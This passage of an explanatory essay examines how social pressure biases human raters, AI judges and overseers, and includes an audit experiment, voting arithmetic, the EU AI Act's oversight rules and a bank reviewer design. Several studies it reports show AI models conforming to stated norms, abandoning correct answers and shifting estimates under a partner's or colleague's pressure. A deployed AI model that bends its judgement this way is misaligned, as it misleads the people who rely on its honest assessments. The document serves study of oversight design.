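| After the colleagues called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

One of the harmless items was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged alone, but unsafe after the colleagues had called it unsafe.

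The arithmetic of voting explains the last row. If the models err independently and each wrongly flags a share p of harmless items, the panel wrongly flags

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If panel members err independently, the panel's error rate is lower than each member's error rate, p, when p is below about 65% and higher when p is above that. The shared message raised the models' individual error rates so far that the panel's vote was wrong more often than its individual members were. The panel's error rate matched what independent errors at those rates would produce. Adding more members of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

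Human raters may be much harder to sway than these models, and larger commercial models varied widely in a further test. But the arithmetic applies to any panel, so a contractor who gives every rater the same hint about what the client likes could lose the protection a panel should provide.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) examined a pressure closer to a player's appeal. Players in a wargame stated their odds of success, and AI judges then decided how difficult the move was. When single judges combined fixed rules with their own judgement, the difficulty closely followed the player's claim, with correlations from −0.60 to −0.93, where −1 would mean that the judge had repeated the player's number. For a panel of four judges, the correlation was 0.09. However, one panel member had a correlation of only −0.14 when it judged alone without the rules, so judging without the rules may explain most of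 the improvement. A player's claim can also be right, in which case a judge should follow it.

### Test items, outside reviewers and time

Baseball graded its umpires against cameras, and an employer can grade raters and overseers by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work. Planted errors can reveal overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists didn't know about the planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether expecting a test makes people more careful.

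The answer key, meant to guard against carelessness, can also become a source of host pressure. If a developer marks its preferred answers as correct, raters who want to keep their jobs will learn to reproduce them.

A regulator or an insurer could appoint reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, as ski jumping's international federation chose its judges. The closest evidence comes from auditing, where partners required smaller corrections when their pay depended on keeping the client. Paying reviewers independently of the developer would remove that motive. But outside reviewers know the product less well, and they may look too hard for faults if the body that appoints them expects some.

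Protected time means reviewers have no countdown or quota. In experiments, pathologists and puzzle solvers made fewer mistakes without a deadline, but the puzzle solvers still followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice. Reviewers may also need a reason to use the extra time. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, incentives significantly reduced overreliance.

### Warning judges about a bias

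Racial bias among basketball referees disappeared after a newspaper reported it, so telling raters about a measured bias might help. None of the trials described here tested this with human raters. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared wrong AI advice with correct advice. All the physicians had already been trained in AI, so the trial can't show what difference the training made.

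Warnings to AI judges have had mixed results. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that had missed faults because they relied on an incomplete record. Presenting the record as less authoritative, or warning that it was incomplete, led Gemini and GPT-5.5 to catch most or all of those faults again. But their false alarms also rose, to about the level without any record. The judges seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether instead of weighing it case by case. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed small effects. The paper also cites a study in which a warning did not reduce the influence of earlier scores on AI judges.

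People who judge AI might overcorrect in the same way. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that measures against overreliance could lead overseers to discount good AI outputs. An employer who warns raters should therefore check for new errors in the opposite direction.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Cameras can show where a ball landed, but many AI outputs have no agreed right answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications and drew on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It found that teams often treat agreement among annotators as proof of quality, although annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding of the task. Annotators could also agree because they are all under the same pressure.

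Harvey and colleagues trace problems in annotation to error, ambiguity, impossible items, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Hidden test items catch plain errors well. But on a subjective question, a "wrong" answer may be an honest difference of opinion, and penalising it would teach raters to conform.

A machine can check whether an AI system meets a numerical standard, but a person may still have to judge whether the standard is the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. Picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably call the result fair.

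Employers can measure the effect of pressure without knowing which judgments are correct, as football researchers did with added time. For example, a developer could tell a random half of its raters that the client prefers short answers, then compare their ratings with those of the other half. A difference would show that the hint had changed the ratings.

Users' reactions are also more informative than a home crowd's noise, because a user who dislikes an answer may have found that it doesn't work, while the crowd just wants its own side to win. A developer who ignored these reactions would lose evidence about what people need, so it makes sense to collect them separately from the raters' scores and combine the two afterwards. If raters see the reactions before scoring, the users' views may count twice. For example, if a developer gives each group half the weight, but seeing the users' scores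 moves raters halfway towards them, the users' real share is 75%.

Publicity can make reviewers more careful, but reviewers who know what the client wants may go along with it if the client will read their verdicts. A company could publish overall error rates and let only an independent auditor see which reviewer made each decision.

### AI judges under pressure

Korea's automated strike zone ended favouritism because the machine used only the pitch's path and the batter's height. An AI judge, however, reads text that can contain an expert's opinion or a manager's wishes. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a stated norm 80 to 88% of the time. It made no significant difference whether a few people had mentioned the norm casually or an executive had ordered it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave human experts' answers more weight than other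 models' answers, so the kind of source may matter even where its rank does not. Social cues may also do more harm than good, since *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

The right answers were known in Wang's audit experiment of November 2026. The nine models estimated six of a fictional manufacturer's balances, such as the allowance for customers who might not pay. Management had recorded an allowance of $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management gave two explanations, each covering half the gap, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

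After a model reached the estimate the evidence supported, the firm's partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief disagreed without offering new evidence. The table shows how often the six GPT-6 and Claude models then moved their estimate more than $110,000 in the requested direction.

| Who disagreed? | Asked for a lower estimate, closer to management's | Asked for a higher, more cautious estimate |
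|---|---|---|
| Partner | 2% | 25% |
| Colleague | 1% | 19% |
| Client's finance chief | 0% | 4% |
| Nobody (the model only had to confirm or revise) | 0% | 4% |

These models resisted pressure from the client but gave in when their own side asked for caution, even though the higher estimate was as unsupported as the lower one. Hu and Qu found a similar imbalance in their models, which followed about 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 17% towards "safe". A developer who counted only missed dangers would not notice this kind of bias.

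The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of trials, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 50%. A firm that switches to a cheaper model may therefore get a judge that gives in to pressure more easily. When the partner hinted at a promotion for the human auditor, the GPT-6 models referred the matter to someone more senior in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

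Career hints from the partner or the client made the models less compliant. They complied in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Incentives have mostly made human auditors more compliant, but Wang's case files made the task easier by setting out the evidence item by item.

Researchers can test AI judges repeatedly. Wang continued each first estimate with 15 different messages, which wouldn't work with a person who remembered the earlier ones. A developer can also remove comments from interested parties before the judge sees a case. But a company that replaces 1,000 raters with one model also replaces 1,000 partly independent opinions with one, and any bias in the model will affect every score.

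### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that authorities use in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

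Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

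Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions overreliance but not social pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act, and that the provider has the explicit duty to make overseers aware of it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but overreliance is also affected by workload and the social environment, which depend on the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court could interpret "authority" and "support" as protection for an overseer who displeases a client, but the wording does not require this.

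A breach would also be hard to prove, because one bad approval doesn't establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review how the oversight worked, for example by checking time stamps for signs that an overseer wasn't paying attention.

### A reviewer with a client waiting

Suppose a bank employee approves an AI agent's actions on a customer's accounts while the customer sits across the desk. Let blocking a harmless payment count as a loss of 1 and approving a harmful one as a loss of 9. Under the threshold model of a doubtful call, the employee should block any payment with more than a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of being harmful. If the customer's annoyance adds a loss of 1 to every refusal, the threshold doubles, and the employee will approve payments with up to a 20% chance of being harmful.

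*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined a similar situation in medicine and noted a sign of overreliance among physicians who received an AI's suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. That result concerns the AI's influence, though, not the patient's impatience.

The bank could instead let the agent carry out reversible actions by itself and require approval only for the rest. A reviewer in another room would see the proposed action and the relevant account history, but not the customer's name, and would record a verdict before reading the agent's justification. The customer would wait ten minutes whatever the verdict, and any refusal would come from the bank, not from a named employee.

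| Safeguard | Pressure it removes | New error it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Fatigue from routine requests | Someone wrongly classes an action as reversible |
| Reviewer in another room | The customer's visible impatience | The reviewer misses a simple explanation that the customer could give |
| Same ten-minute wait for everyone | Deadline, and blame for delay | An urgent payment arrives too late |
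| Customer's name hidden | Favour towards important customers | The reviewer doesn't recognise a customer with a known fraud problem |
| Verdict before the agent's justification | Overreliance on a persuasive explanation | The reviewer defends a first verdict that the explanation should have changed |
| Second reviewer for the largest payments | One reviewer's wish to avoid trouble | More harmless payments blocked |
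| Refusal in the bank's name | Fear of a personal complaint | Careless refusals, because nobody has to answer for them |
| Hidden tests, checked by an auditor from outside the branch | The branch manager's wish for quick approvals | Reviewers learn to recognise the tests |

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the idea behind the early verdict to social science done with AI. Researchers must approve each step before seeing the results, so a welcome result can't influence the approval. The paper argues that such a workflow can greatly reduce failures, but it includes no observations of how the researchers made their decisions.

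A second reviewer is worth having only when approving a harmful payment costs far more than blocking a harmless one. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payment requests, 20 of them harmful, and each reviewer blocks 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. With one reviewer, the bank approves four harmful payments and blocks 98 harmless ones on average. If two reviewers judge independently and either can block a payment, the bank approves fewer than one harmful payment on average but blocks 186 harmless ones. The second reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if approving a harmful payment costs more than about 28 times as much as blocking a harmless one. In practice, the second reviewer would help less, because two people looking at the same evidence tend to make some of the same mistakes.

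The bank would also need many tests to tell whether a waiting customer still influences its reviewers. If reviewers normally catch 80% of planted harmful requests, planting 50 with a customer waiting and 50 without would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 400 of each, the margin would be under six points. The tests should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, so that the bank can tell whether reviewers have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or have changed how readily they approve requests in general.
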